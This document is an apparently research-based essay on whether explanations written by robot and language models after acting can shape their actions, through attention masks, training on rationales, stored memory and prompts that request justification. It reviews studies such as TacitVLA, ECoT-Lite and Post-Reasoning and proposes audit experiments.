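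Suppose a researcher lets the main model continue writing after the subtask, to see more of what a model like this is doing. The log shows "pick up the plate", then FAST tokens that encode a reach to the left, and then the arm reaching left. This looks like a log from ECoT, where the reasoning is followed by action tokens that the robot carries out.

The attention mask shows otherwise:

| | Reads the subtask | Reads the FAST tokens | Drives the motors |
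|---|---|---|---|
| FAST tokens | Yes | Earlier ones only | No |
| Action expert | Yes | No | Yes |

Black and colleagues blocked the expert from reading the FAST tokens because the tokens encode the same movement as the expert's output, and the expert could have copied them during training. If a researcher replaced the tokens with ones for a reach to the right, the arm would still reach left. The tokens match the arm's movement because the model produces both from the same images and subtask, and learned both from the same recorded movements.

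To test how much the subtask affects the robot's movement, a researcher has to measure the action expert's output or the movement of the arm itself. Swapping the subtask for a different one and counting how often the FAST tokens change would measure the effect on an output that the robot doesn't use. In π0.5 the subtask also reaches the action expert, so it would be correct to conclude that the subtask can affect the movement, but the size of that effect could be quite different. In a model whose expert couldn't read the text, the tokens might change every time while the arm moved exactly as before.

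The opposite mistake is to conclude that a reason came too late because it appears after the action tokens. A developer might change the format so that the model adds "because it is the nearest dish" after the FAST tokens. If the action expert starts only after the main model has finished writing, and the mask lets it read the added sentence, the reason can still influence the movement. The FAST tokens could then also influence the movement through the added sentence, because the model had them available when it wrote that sentence.

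Diagrams of these models can cause a similar confusion when they show a barrier between the action expert and the main model, labelled "knowledge insulation" or "stop gradient". The barrier keeps the expert's training errors from changing the main model's weights. As Choghari and colleagues point out, it doesn't change the numbers the model computes when it runs. The expert can still read the main model's internal states, including those for any text that the attention mask allows.

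### Why developers separate the words from the movement

Writing takes time, and a robot that is still writing may be late to act. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context VLA*, measured the delay for three versions of a robot model on the same graphics processor:

| Version | Time per decision | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 73 ms | 13.6 |
| Writes a rationale of about 256 tokens first | 359 ms | 2.8 |
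| Reads a description from other software | 78 ms | 12.8 |

In the last version, tools that detect objects and estimate depth supply facts such as where the mug is relative to the gripper. The model reads this description at key moments instead of writing its own, which is much faster because a model can process supplied text all at once but has to write one token at a time. The model reads the description before acting, so it can influence the action, but it contains the tools' findings and not the model's reasoning.

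Jiang and colleagues treat ten decisions per second as acceptable for a robot and a hundred as high performance. The version that writes a rationale falls well short of both. How much the delay matters depends on the task. In *VLALAGBENCH*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested simulated robots on targets moving at 10 centimetres per second. A delay of 100 milliseconds reduced the success rate from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task, but only from 86.5% to 74.0% on another. During the 359 milliseconds that Yang and colleagues measured, a target at that speed would move about 3.6 centimetres, easily enough to make a gripper miss a handle.

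Even without a rationale, writing an action as tokens can be too slow. Driess and colleagues report that one model took about 750 milliseconds to write the tokens for one second of movement. That allows about 1.3 decisions per second, while a related model with an action expert reached 10 per second. This delay is a reason to generate movement outside the text stream, and a further reason not to make the robot wait for its explanation.

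The robot can use older text without performing worse. In simulations by Duan and colleagues, the original ECoT took about five seconds per step and succeeded on 70.3% of tasks, while the asynchronous version took about 0.7 seconds and succeeded on 77.5%. Developers therefore have good reason to choose designs in which the latest text doesn't affect the current movement.

An outsider who doesn't have access to a robot's code can also compare how fast it makes decisions with how fast it writes. If a robot makes ten new decisions per second but finishes only one paragraph per second, it must make most of those decisions using an older paragraph, an unfinished one or no text.

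## How explanations act through training and memory

An explanation written after an action cannot affect that action, but explanations can still influence behaviour in two ways. Training a system to write explanations can change how it acts (the training route), and a system may read its earlier explanations at later steps (the memory route).

### How learning to explain changes the action

During training, a program shows the model an example text and computes a loss, which is larger the less probable the model found each token. The program then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. For an action-first example with input x, action a and rationale r, the loss is

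L = −log p(a | x) − log p(r | x, a).

The second term measures only how well the model predicts the rationale. But the same weights compute both probabilities, so adjusting them to predict the rationale usually changes the model's actions too.

A short calculation gives the direction of this side effect. Let ∇ stand for the list of numbers showing how fast a quantity grows as each weight increases. If the program takes a small step of size η that makes r more probable, the log-probability of an action a′ on another input x′ changes by about

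η × (∇log p(a′ | x′) · ∇log p(r | x, a)),

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results. The sum is positive if the same weight changes make both the rationale and the action more probable. It is negative if the two conflict, and close to zero if they depend on different weights.

A navigation agent can only learn to predict "door on the left" if its weights extract the door's position from the image. That information is then also available when the agent chooses a turn. The agent may therefore turn correctly because it was trained on thousands of sentences about doors, even though the sentence it writes after the turn did not affect that turn.

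Whether the training text puts the reasons before or after the action affects what the model learns to do. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the two orders in driving and robot models at the car maker Li Auto. Reason-first training raises p(a | x, r), the probability of action a given input x and reasons r, so the model can learn to derive the action from the reasoning text. Action-first training raises p(a | x), so the model has to derive the action from the images and the instruction. The action-first models outperformed models trained with no reasoning text, which fits the idea that learning to explain can improve actions.

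Training a model on rationales can affect its actions even when a separate action expert produces them, because the rationale's loss changes the main model that the expert reads from. A "stop gradient" barrier doesn't prevent this, since it blocks only the expert's errors from reaching the main model.

A model can learn from reasoning during training without having to write any text once deployed. In *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026), an extra component pulls the model's internal state for each action towards a numerical encoding of the reasoning for that phase of the task. The developers remove this component after training, leaving an ordinary robot model with different weights. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) also favours training on reasoning text over making the robot write it before each movement, but warns that noisy text can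 harm what the model learns about acting.

### Small language models trained with the label first

Experiments with small language models had already shown the training route at work in 2024. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, studied distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the output of a larger "teacher". The teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, received each training question with its correct answer and wrote a rationale. The researchers then trained students on the labels alone, on rationales followed by labels, and on labels followed by rationales. They also repeated both orders with the words of each rationale shuffled. These are the accuracies, in per cent, on a set of commonsense questions:

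| Training text | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 63.11 | 67.77 | 68.53 |
| Rationale, then label | 67.20 | 70.83 | 70.61 |
| Label, then rationale | 70.92 | 72.56 | 72.64 |
| Shuffled rationale, then label | 34.56 | 19.37 | 25.80 |
| Label, then shuffled rationale | 69.56 | 72.19 | 71.13 |

Putting the label first gave the best results for all three students on all three question sets. A student trained this way can stop after writing the label, so the improvement must come from training.

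The experiment's most informative results come from shuffling the words in the rationales. Shuffling severely hurt performance when the rationale came first, because the student learned to produce jumbled text and then had to answer after it. When the label came first, shuffling made almost no difference, and the students gained about as much from "Baseball a faster throw to ability greater" as from a proper sentence about why a bodybuilder can throw faster than a nerd.

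The choice of words did matter. From rationales averaging about 36 tokens, Wadhwa and colleagues kept only the 15 words that had most affected the label in a model that gave its reasons before the label. Student models trained with these words after the label did as well as those trained with full rationales. Fifteen words chosen only for being similar in meaning to the label gave almost no benefit. The students seem to have learned which ideas connect a question to its answer without needing the full argument. So a rise in accuracy after training on rationales is not evidence that a model reasons in the way its rationales describe.

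The researchers also used a tool to estimate which token GPT-2 would choose if it stopped at a given layer. Among questions that all versions answered correctly, the version trained on labels followed by rationales typically gave the right label a probability above 0.6 by layer 32. The version trained on labels alone did not reach that level until layer 44. Training on rationales had changed how the model computed the label, even though it produced the label before writing any explanation.

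Training a model to explain its answers does not always make them more accurate. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking* (first titled *Post-Semantic-Thinking*), tested putting the rationale before the answer and after it on 12 kinds of question. On commonsense questions, training with rationales after the answers raised GPT2-Large's accuracy to 56.42%, from 52.66% with answers alone. But the same change lowered T5-Large's accuracy from 86.48% to 83.78% on questions about dates, and from 31.33% to 28.00% on joining the last letters of words. On school mathematics, both models did slightly better with the rationale first than with the answer first, though neither got more than 7% of the problems right.

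Chen, Zhou and colleagues suggest that a rationale placed after the answer acts as an "error amplifier". They argue that a model that gets the answer wrong produces a strange justification for it, which increases the loss and makes training concentrate on hard questions. They measured a growing gap in loss between questions the model got right and those it got wrong. But in their training formula the rationale follows the correct answer, not the model's own wrong one, so their explanation doesn't quite match how the model was trained. The gap could simply mean that the rationales for hard questions are hard to predict.

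Similar training also seems to help larger and newer models. In *Post-Reasoning*, tuning models on answers followed by justifications improved accuracy in 91.11% of the settings tested.

### Three robot policies and one cell of the attention mask

A robot can benefit from reasoning text in two ways, by learning to write it and by reading it before each movement. *TacitVLA*, published in October 2026, separates these two effects more carefully than earlier work. The researchers trained three versions of the same robot model on the same demonstrations.

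The Explicit Reasoning policy learns to write reasoning text, and its action expert reads that text before computing a movement. The TacitVLA policy learns from the same text, but its action expert cannot read it. The No Reasoning policy never learns to write reasoning.

A training example for the first two policies starts with the context c, which contains the instruction, camera images and the state of the robot. The reasoning text r comes next, followed by the movement as tokens, and finally the positions where the action expert computes the movement. As in π0.5, the movement appears twice and only the expert's version drives the robot. The loss is

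L = L_movement + λ · L_text,

where L_movement measures the expert's errors, L_text measures the main model's errors on the reasoning and the movement tokens, and λ sets how much the text counts. Explicit Reasoning and TacitVLA share this loss, and their training differs in one cell of the attention mask. The cell determines whether the expert's positions can read the reasoning positions.

With this mask, the reasoning cannot reach the expert indirectly either. The context comes before the reasoning, so the context contains nothing about it, and in both policies the mask also hides from the expert the movement tokens that follow the reasoning.

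When the robot runs, Explicit Reasoning computes p(a | c, r), while TacitVLA and No Reasoning both compute p(a | c). On tasks without a written memory, TacitVLA and No Reasoning differ mainly in their weights, so comparing them measures the effect of explanations through training.

The researchers tested the policies on LIBERO-Plus, a set of 10,030 simulated manipulation cases with changes such as new camera angles and lighting, and on 441 simulated driving scenes:

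| | No Reasoning | Explicit Reasoning | TacitVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned to write reasoning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expert reads the current reasoning | No | Yes | No |
| LIBERO-Plus success | 67.6% | 73.5% | 72.9% |
| LIBERO-Plus time per decision | 147 ms | 497 ms | 147 ms |
| Driving scene score | 46.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% |
| Driving time per decision | 127 ms | 269 ms | 127 ms |

Learning to write its reasoning improved TacitVLA's results by 5.3 points in manipulation and 6.1 points in driving, although it wrote no text during these tests. For the paper's illustrations, the researchers had it write its reasoning after each movement was ready, in sentences such as "Slow down due to the vehicle crossing ahead." Writing these sentences did not change the movements, although learning to write such sentences had helped to shape them.

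This is strong evidence for the training route, with some reservations. The researchers trained each policy once for these two tests, so their small error margins reflect only repeated evaluations, and a second training run might shift a score by a point or two. TacitVLA also processed more text per training step than No Reasoning, and it runs with a prompt that asks for reasoning even when it writes none, so the prompt could account for some of the gain. The study also didn't train a version on shuffled reasoning. The training text for LIBERO names the relevant objects and gives their locations, and Wadhwa and colleagues' results raise the possibility that those words alone would be enough to produce the gain.

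### What equal scores leave open

TacitVLA and Explicit Reasoning have nearly equal average scores, and *TacitVLA* concludes that learning to write the reasoning is enough. That conclusion is fair for average performance on these tests, but the similar scores don't show that the text Explicit Reasoning reads has no effect on its actions.

A car that brakes whenever its text mentions a pedestrian may perform just as well as one that detects pedestrians directly in the image, if the text is nearly always right. But changing the text would affect only the first car.

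Large differences between TacitVLA and Explicit Reasoning also nearly cancel out in the LIBERO-Plus average. With altered sensor input, TacitVLA succeeded in 60.0% of about 1,600 cases and Explicit Reasoning in 51.1%. With changed camera viewpoints, TacitVLA succeeded in 42.2% of about 1,600 cases and Explicit Reasoning in 51.5%. In the driving test, Explicit Reasoning travelled 1.01 km per at-fault collision or off-road event, compared with 0.87 km for both TacitVLA and No Reasoning.

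These differences don't show that the text caused particular movements either. The two policies have different weights because the mask was in place throughout training, and Explicit Reasoning may have learned to use camera images differently. Testing whether one of its movements depended on the text would require changing the text while keeping the weights and images fixed. Lin and colleagues did this with a reason-first driving model. When they replaced its reasoning with incorrect reasoning, its score for choosing the right direction fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. So a model can depend heavily on text it reads, whether or not another model could do equally well without it.

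### When writing the reasoning still helps

Earlier experiments suggest that training alone is not always enough. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) modified ECoT, the design in which a robot reasons before it acts, to use less computation. Their ECoT-Lite versions learn from the reasoning but don't write it out when the robot runs.

In reasoning dropout, the training text contains the reasoning followed by the action, but some examples omit the reasoning, so the model also learns to act without it. Scaffolding uses the same kind of text but excludes the reasoning from the loss, so the model can read the reasoning during training but doesn't learn to write it. In pre-training, the model first learns only to write reasoning and then only to act. In co-training, it learns both at once from separate examples.

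The researchers tested all of these on simulated LIBERO-90 tasks, and the most promising ones on a real robot arm:

| Version | Reasoning counts in the loss | Writes reasoning when it runs | Simulated success | Real-robot success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | No | No | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Co-training | Yes | No | 69.3% | |
| Scaffolding | No | No | 70.3% | |
| Pre-training | Yes | No | 72.8% | 69.4% |
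| Reasoning dropout | Yes | No | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Full ECoT | Yes | Yes | 76.6% | 77.5% |

Scaffolding and dropout differ only in whether the model learns to predict the reasoning, so comparing them isolates the second term of the loss. Learning to predict the reasoning adds 6.1 points in simulation. Pre-training and co-training use the same reasoning data, but pre-training gains 5.4 points and co-training only 1.9. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues suspect that a model learning both tasks at once may end up using separate weights for each, so learning the reasoning would do little to improve its actions. In the formula above, the two lists of weight changes would hardly overlap.

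In simulation, the dropout version did as well as full ECoT without writing out any reasoning, but on the real robot full ECoT led it by 17 points. The robot without written reasoning more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. The researchers suggest that LIBERO-90's reasoning varies so little that a model can absorb it during training, while the real tasks are more diverse. The real-robot scores have standard errors of four to five points, so full ECoT's lead over dropout is fairly convincing, but its eight-point lead over pre-training could be partly chance.

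TacitVLA's manipulation and closed-loop driving tests were all in simulation, so its success without reading the text may not carry over to more varied settings. The two studies also trained their models differently. A dropout model learns to use reasoning when it is available and then must act without it, whereas TacitVLA's expert never receives it.

### Text that returns at the next step

The memory route can also be written as a formula. Let M_t be the text stored before step t, and x_t the other input. An action-first system with a written memory chooses its action from

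p(a_t | x_t, M_t)

and then writes r_t. The next memory, M_{t+1}, is M_t with r_t added. The rationale r_t cannot affect a_t, but it can affect a_{t+1} and every later action that has it in its context.

Suppose the online shop's agent refunds a broken mug and then writes "The parcel was badly packed." If this sentence stays in the conversation, the agent may read it at the next step and decide to alert the warehouse. If an experimenter replaced it with "The customer dropped the mug", the refund would not change, but the agent might not send the alert.

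*NavGPT* (Zhou, Hong and Wu, 2023) describes an early navigation agent that carries its reasoning from one decision to the next. The agent uses GPT-4 to follow walking instructions through simulated buildings. At each step, a program turns the camera views into text and adds a history of earlier observations, reasoning and actions. As the agent climbs a staircase, it writes that it is at the bottom of the stairs, then that it is on them, and later that it is almost at the top. Each statement is included in the prompt for the next decision.

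Within a step, NavGPT writes its reasoning before choosing where to go. Its reasoning can therefore influence both the current move and later ones.

Zhou and colleagues argue that the stored reasoning helps the agent follow a plan over many steps, but they did not test the agent without it. Their experiments varied the visual information, such as the width of each camera view and whether the agent knew the distance to objects. The stored observations and actions may already contain much of what the agent needs, since GPT-4 used them alone to write a walking instruction for a completed route. NavGPT shows that stored reasoning could reach later decisions in a working system, but not how much it affected them.

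A stored rationale can also outlast the evidence for it. GPT-3.5 condenses NavGPT's old observations before they enter the history, to keep the prompt short. If the agent misjudges a room, its mistaken statement may stay in the prompt after the details that would have revealed the error are gone.

### Counting button presses

*TacitVLA* includes a task, Press Button, in which written memory seems to make a large difference. A simulated robot sees two numbers on a table. It must press the left button as many times as the first number, the middle button as many times as the second, and then the right button once to confirm. A camera image taken halfway through doesn't show how many presses the robot has already made.

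Explicit Reasoning and TacitVLA each keep a ledger of the subtasks they have written so far. Explicit Reasoning writes the next subtask before it moves, while TacitVLA computes the movement first and writes the entry during the movement. Writing the entry takes TacitVLA 66 milliseconds, and the movement lasts about seven seconds. TacitVLA starts moving after 171 milliseconds, compared with 236 for Explicit Reasoning. Both can read the entry at the next step.

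No Reasoning succeeded in 7.7% of attempts, Explicit Reasoning in 73.3% and TacitVLA in 74.3%. This is a huge difference, but it combines the two routes:

| | Without a ledger | With a ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained to write subtasks | No Reasoning: 7.7% | Not tested |
| Trained to write subtasks | Not tested | Explicit Reasoning: 73.3%; TacitVLA: 74.3% |

The No Reasoning version lacks both the training and the ledger, so its low score can't show which absence caused it. Two untested combinations could separate the effects. A policy trained to write subtasks but run without a ledger would show the effect of training alone, and a policy that reads a ledger written by other software would show the value of the memory.

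The ledger probably accounts for most of the difference. On the three other tasks from the same benchmark, all three policies scored within about a point of one another, so neither the training nor the ledger added much. Press Button is the one task where the count exists only in the ledger. On a different set of counting tasks, where all the policies could also consult up to 32 earlier camera frames, No Reasoning scored 79.0%, Explicit Reasoning 86.7% and TacitVLA 89.5%. A written record seems to matter less when the images contain some of the same information.

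The largest gain reported for TacitVLA, 17.1 percentage points over No Reasoning, is an average over the four tasks, and Press Button contributes nearly all of it. The average is therefore mainly evidence about tasks that need a written record. The gains of 5.3 and 6.1 points in the tests without a ledger are better estimates of what training adds.

The ledger can influence the next action even if it describes the last one inaccurately. The main model writes each entry from the same context that the expert uses to compute the movement, but it doesn't read the computed movement. Each entry names the subtask that the robot attempted, even if the attempt failed. The ledger matched the count in the instruction at the end of 99.7% of TacitVLA's Press Button episodes, but the robot succeeded in only 74.3% of them. In every failure, the ledger matched the instructed count but the number of physical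 presses didn't. If the robot misses the button on its third try, the ledger can still list three presses, which may lead the robot to move on to the next button.

### Checking the training targets and the stored text

To check whether rationales could have shaped an action through training, an auditor needs the training examples in their final form and a record of which tokens count towards the loss. Rationales could have shaped the action if their tokens count and the resulting loss changes weights that the action depends on. This is possible even if the deployed software never writes a rationale, since its model may have been shaped by millions of them during training. The auditor should also look for extra training components like the one in *Reasoning Without Inference Cost*, because these leave no trace in the deployed model's structure.

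Finding rationales among the training targets doesn't show how much they changed the system. To measure that, the auditor needs to compare the system with a second model trained on the same examples without the rationales, ideally over several training runs. A third model, trained on rationales with their words shuffled, would show whether the effect depends on the sentences or only on the words in them. Auditors who cannot retrain the system can say that the rationales could have affected it through training, but not by how much.

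The memory route is easier to test because testing it requires no retraining. The auditor first lists everything that survives from one step to the next, including the conversation history, any ledgers, summaries and files the agent writes, and the internal states the software saves to avoid repeating work. If the auditor deletes a sentence from the prompt but the software keeps the internal states computed from it, the sentence can still affect the next action.

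The auditor then runs the system on the same tasks and clears the stored rationales before every action, leaving the observations and the record of past actions in place. Clearing them only once, halfway through, is not enough, because an earlier rationale may already have changed where the robot went and therefore what its new camera images show. To test a single step, the auditor can restore the same inputs and random draws and compare the next action with and without the stored rationales.

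An empty memory can carry information. In Press Button, an empty ledger means the robot has not pressed anything yet, so a robot that loses its ledger may start counting from zero again. Adding one false press to the ledger is a more precise test. If the robot then stops one press early, its next actions depend on the ledger's contents.

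## How the request for an explanation affects the action

A model often explains its actions because the prompt asks it to. The model reads that request before it acts, so the request can change the action even when the explanation comes too late to affect it.

*Post-Reasoning* measures this effect. Its equations add the request, q, to the formulas for the two orders, with x as the question, a as the answer and r as the written reasoning. A model asked to think step by step generates

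p(r | x, q) · p(a | x, q, r),

and a model asked to answer first and justify afterwards generates

p(a | x, q) · p(r | x, q, a).

In the answer-first formula, q includes the request for a justification and affects both the answer and the justification, so removing the request can change both. Someone who finds that answers with justifications are better than answers without them may credit the justifications for an improvement that the request caused.

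### Adding "and justify your answer"

The two prompts in *Post-Reasoning* contained the same instructions, three examples and a question. One ended with "State the final answer immediately" and the other with "State the final answer immediately and justify your answer." In the main experiment, the researchers turned off the models' hidden reasoning.

They tested 13 models on nine sets of questions, which gives 117 pairs of scores. Accuracy rose with the request in 99 pairs (84.62%), stayed the same in two and fell in 16. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

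| Model and test | No request | Request to justify | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, graduate-level science (GPQA) | 43.60 | 58.65 | +15.05 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, varied reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 60.87 | 70.60 | +9.73 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, school competition mathematics (AMC 8) | 19.78 | 28.73 | +8.95 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, harder competition mathematics (HMMT February) | 6.49 | 6.49 | 0.00 |
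| Ministral-3-14B, school word problems (GSM8K) | 28.89 | 27.22 | −1.67 |
| Gemma-3-12B, upper-school competition mathematics (AMC 12) | 8.49 | 6.64 | −1.85 |
| Gemma-3-27B, graduate-level science (GPQA) | 36.18 | 34.16 | −2.02 |

The paper reports an average relative gain of 15.57%, which makes the effect sound larger than it usually is. Llama-3.1-8B doubled its score on HMMT February, but only from 1.44% to 2.88%. The spacing of the scores suggests a test of 416 problems, so the model solved about six more. Gemma-3-12B's fall on AMC 12 was about five problems out of 271. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, and changes this small could easily be chance. But 99 rises against 16 falls would be very surprising if the request had no effect, even given that several of the models and tests are closely related.

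Other experiments found a similar effect, with less control over the prompt. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025), GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 labeled documents, with or without quoting supporting passages after the label. Accuracy was higher when the prompt asked for passages in nine of ten comparisons. The largest rise was from 73.3% to 83.5%, for GPT-4 on health claims, and the one fall was from 89.2% to 88.5%. The examples in the prompt apparently also changed, from labels alone to labels with passages, and the added passages may have contributed to the higher accuracy.

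In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems and found that adding "Provide a complete explanation." to the prompt raised accuracy by 6.2 percentage points. But the prompt did not specify whether the answer or the explanation should come first. The models explained themselves in 58% of responses without the request and in 93% with it, so some of the gain may come from reasoning they wrote before answering.

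### Stopping before the justification

A program can stop the model as soon as it finishes its answer. By then the model has computed the answer from the question and the request, so the answer is the same whether or not a justification follows. The gain in accuracy remains when the model is stopped before it writes the justification, so the justification's text cannot cause the gain.

*Post-Reasoning* used this cut-off to measure speed. Answers arrived 0.02 to 0.07 seconds later when the prompt also requested an explanation. The median answer was complete after 10.9 tokens with the request and 10.5 without it, so the models had almost no room to reason in writing before answering.

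This argument applies only if the models have no hidden reasoning. In a separate test with hidden reasoning turned on, Qwen3-8B scored 23.51% on AMC 8 without the request for an explanation and 91.79% with it. Without the request, the model left its reasoning block empty on 78% of the problems, apparently because it treated "State the final answer immediately" as an instruction not to think. Much of the gain probably came from text that the model wrote before answering. The request again changed the answers, but here partly by changing how much the model reasoned first.

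### Asking for something other than a justification

Any extra request might help, whatever it asks for. To check this, the researchers had three of the models answer first and then give a summary, a statement of confidence or a justification. Their comparison leaves out the scores with no request, but the same three models' scores elsewhere in the paper supply them. The averages, in per cent, are:

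| Request | GPQA | Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.71 | 41.61 | 20.77 |
| Summary | 32.59 | 43.54 | 20.24 |
| Confidence | 34.53 | 44.40 | 21.05 |
| Justification | 35.88 | 45.26 | 21.76 |

Asking for a justification gave the best average on all three tests, so what the prompt asks for seems to matter. But the differences are small. On GPQA, models answered on average about six more questions correctly when asked for a justification than when asked for their confidence. The confidence prompt also asked for "a brief explanation", so it was partly a request for a justification too.

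Compared with making no request, asking for a summary lowered accuracy on GPQA and GSM8K, but on MMLU-Pro it raised accuracy about half as much as asking for a justification did. Most of the MMLU-Pro gain from asking for a justification came from one model, Llama-3.1-8B, which rose by 9.70 points while the other two rose by 0.14 and 1.10. Some models may simply do badly when a prompt ends with only an instruction to answer immediately, and adding almost any further task could weaken that instruction.

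### Preparing for later tokens

*Post-Reasoning* proposes, more specifically, that a model does some of the computation for later tokens while it produces the current one, so having to justify an answer shapes how the model computes that answer. As support, it cites the 2024 paper *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, which tested for pre-caching, meaning computation that is useless for the current token but useful for later ones.

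The 2024 paper measured pre-caching using "myopic training." In ordinary training, an error on a later token can change what the model computes at earlier positions. Myopic training blocks that signal, so the model never learns to compute information early for later tokens. In an artificial task, some outputs depended on the sines of the ten previous inputs. The ordinary model learned to compute each sine when its input arrived, before it was needed for an output. In one version of the task, its error was 0.016, compared with 0.97 for the myopic model.

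Preparation mattered much less for ordinary text. A myopic GPT-2, which never prepares for later tokens, had a loss of 3.40, compared with 3.28 for a normal one. A version that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33. The gap between the myopic and normal models is small by comparison, so most of what helped later tokens also helped with the prediction the model was making at the time (breadcrumbs).

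Even where pre-caching happens, it does not explain why the answers improve. Pre-caching is by definition work that does not help with the present token, and it uses capacity. The myopic GPT-2 predicted the first tokens of a text better than the normal model did, because it could put all its computation into the next token. If pre-caching were the only effect, we would expect slightly worse answers from a model that has to justify them.

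Preparing to give a justification can improve the answer only if the prepared material also helps with the answer. Suppose the question is 17 × 6 + 5. A justification will need the intermediate result, 102, and a model that computes 102 early is more likely to answer 107. But 102 is useful for the answer even without a request for a justification, so we also need to explain why the model computes it more reliably when the prompt contains the request.

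The request may change the kind of answer the model imitates. In the text that models learn from, people who have to defend an answer may take more care over it than people who blurt one out. A model that has learned this pattern could answer better when asked to justify its answer, without preparing any of the justification. *Post-Reasoning* also suggests that the way a prompt sets up the response could account for the gains, and its prompt experiments don't separate this effect from the effect of preparing a justification.

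### Training on the justification but not the answer

The researchers also trained ten of the models to justify answers, using about 3,500 mathematics problems. Each model received a problem with its correct answer and wrote its own justification. The training loss then covered only the justification:

L = −Σ log p(r_i | x, a, r_1, …, r_{i−1}),

where r_i is the justification's i-th token. The usual term for the answer, −log p(a | x), is missing, so the training never directly rewarded the model for giving the correct answer first.

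The trained models were still more accurate than the original models in 82 of 90 comparisons when the original models received no request for an explanation, and in 66 when they received one. Gemma-3-12B's score on AMC 8 rose from 16.04% with no request to 17.16% with the request and 24.63% after training. Some scores fell after training. Ministral-3-8B scored 36.18% on GPQA with no request, 37.98% with the request and 35.51% after training.

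Putting the answer back into the loss lowered accuracy in all nine comparisons, by 0.80 to 4.17 points. The comparisons covered three models on three tests, with three training runs each.

This is good evidence that learning to justify answers can improve them, as earlier experiments on training with rationales also suggest. The result doesn't require models to prepare their justifications early, although *Post-Reasoning* takes it as support for that idea. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* describes two ways that an error on a later token can affect what a model computes at an earlier position. The training signal can pass back through the internal states at that position, which teaches the model to prepare. It can also change weights that the model uses at every position, which the paper calls circuit sharing. Through circuit sharing, learning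 to write "17 × 6 = 102" in a justification may improve the weights that multiply numbers when the model answers.

Myopic training could distinguish between these explanations. The researchers would train on the justifications again, but block the training signal from passing back into the internal states that produce the answer. If the answers improved just as much, circuit sharing would be enough to explain the gain. They would also need to remove any restatement of the answer from the justifications, because a phrase such as "so the result is 107" would put the answer back into the loss.

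### How far ahead models plan

Recent research on planning gives some support to the idea of early preparation, mostly over short distances. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) used probes (simple classifiers) to look for properties of a coming response, such as its length, in a model's internal states before it had written a word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object that successful predictions don't show planning. A model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 needs no plan, yet a probe could predict many of its future tokens. They count something as a plan only if it causes the later word and changes the words leading up to it.

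They tested this with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an accountant". The model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". Of the five Qwen3 models they examined internally, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" when needed. Inside the models, they found features that represented the coming noun. Switching these off made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely where the model had failed to choose it.

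So a model's internal representation of a word it has not yet written can affect the word before it. A planned justification would likewise have to affect an answer that comes before it. But "accountant" comes immediately after "an", while most of a justification comes much later than the answer. When Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete rhyming couplets, even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

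Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found planning over a whole line of verse in 23 models, the smallest with one billion parameters. They changed a model's internal states at a single position near the end of the first line, to push the model towards a different rhyme. The second line then often ended with the new rhyme, and the words before it changed to suit. Gemma 2 9B had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing", and after the push it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". A model might respond to such a push without planning that far when left alone, but lines written without a push also led towards the right rhyme more often than chance. The disagreement with Hanna and Ameisen is therefore not only about how models respond to a push.

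Whether a model uses a plan may depend on the model and the task. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) could read information about planned words from larger models in three families, but found that the positions holding this information influenced the output in only some of them. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to predict models' tokens up to eight ahead as they reasoned. Accuracy generally dropped with distance, but predictions reached further when the reasoning followed a regular pattern. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise found short planning horizons for text generated from a grammar and longer ones for pathfinding tasks.

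These experiments make it plausible that a model is already preparing some of its justification when it answers. They don't test whether that preparation improves the answer, so pre-caching remains a guess about why the request for an explanation works.

### Differences between the two prompts

The prompts compared in *Post-Reasoning* differ in more than whether they ask for a justification. Adding the request also makes the prompt longer and gives "immediately" less weight. The wording quoted above comes from the appendix, but the main text prints a longer version that also tells the model to write "Answer:" before its answer. If some runs used the longer version, a clearer answer format could account for part of the gain in those runs. *Post-Reasoning* did not test several phrasings of the request, so it is hard to know how much the gain depends on these particular words.

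The open models also had a lower token limit without the request (2,048) than with it (4,096). This probably matters little, since the typical answer was complete after about 11 tokens. But the lower limit might cut off a model before it answered if it ignored the instruction and worked through the problem first. Using the same limit for both prompts would rule this out.

### Separating the request from the text

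An experiment can measure the effects of the request and the written rationale separately by running the same trained model under three conditions:

| Condition | Prompt asks for a reason | Model writes the reason |
|---|---|---|
| No request | No | No |
| Request, then cut-off | Yes | No |
| Request, then full rationale | Yes | Yes |

The effect of the request is the difference between the no-request and cut-off conditions, and the effect of writing the text is the difference between the cut-off and full-rationale conditions.

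Suppose the online shop's agent handles 1,000 recorded complaints, and can either issue a refund or send a replacement. It issues 520 refunds when it isn't asked for reasons, 580 when it is asked but cut off before it writes them, and 580 when it writes them in full. The request has added 60 refunds, and writing the reasons has added none. If the last number were 640 instead, the written reasons would seem to affect the action. For example, a program might reject tool calls with weak reasons and ask the agent to try again.

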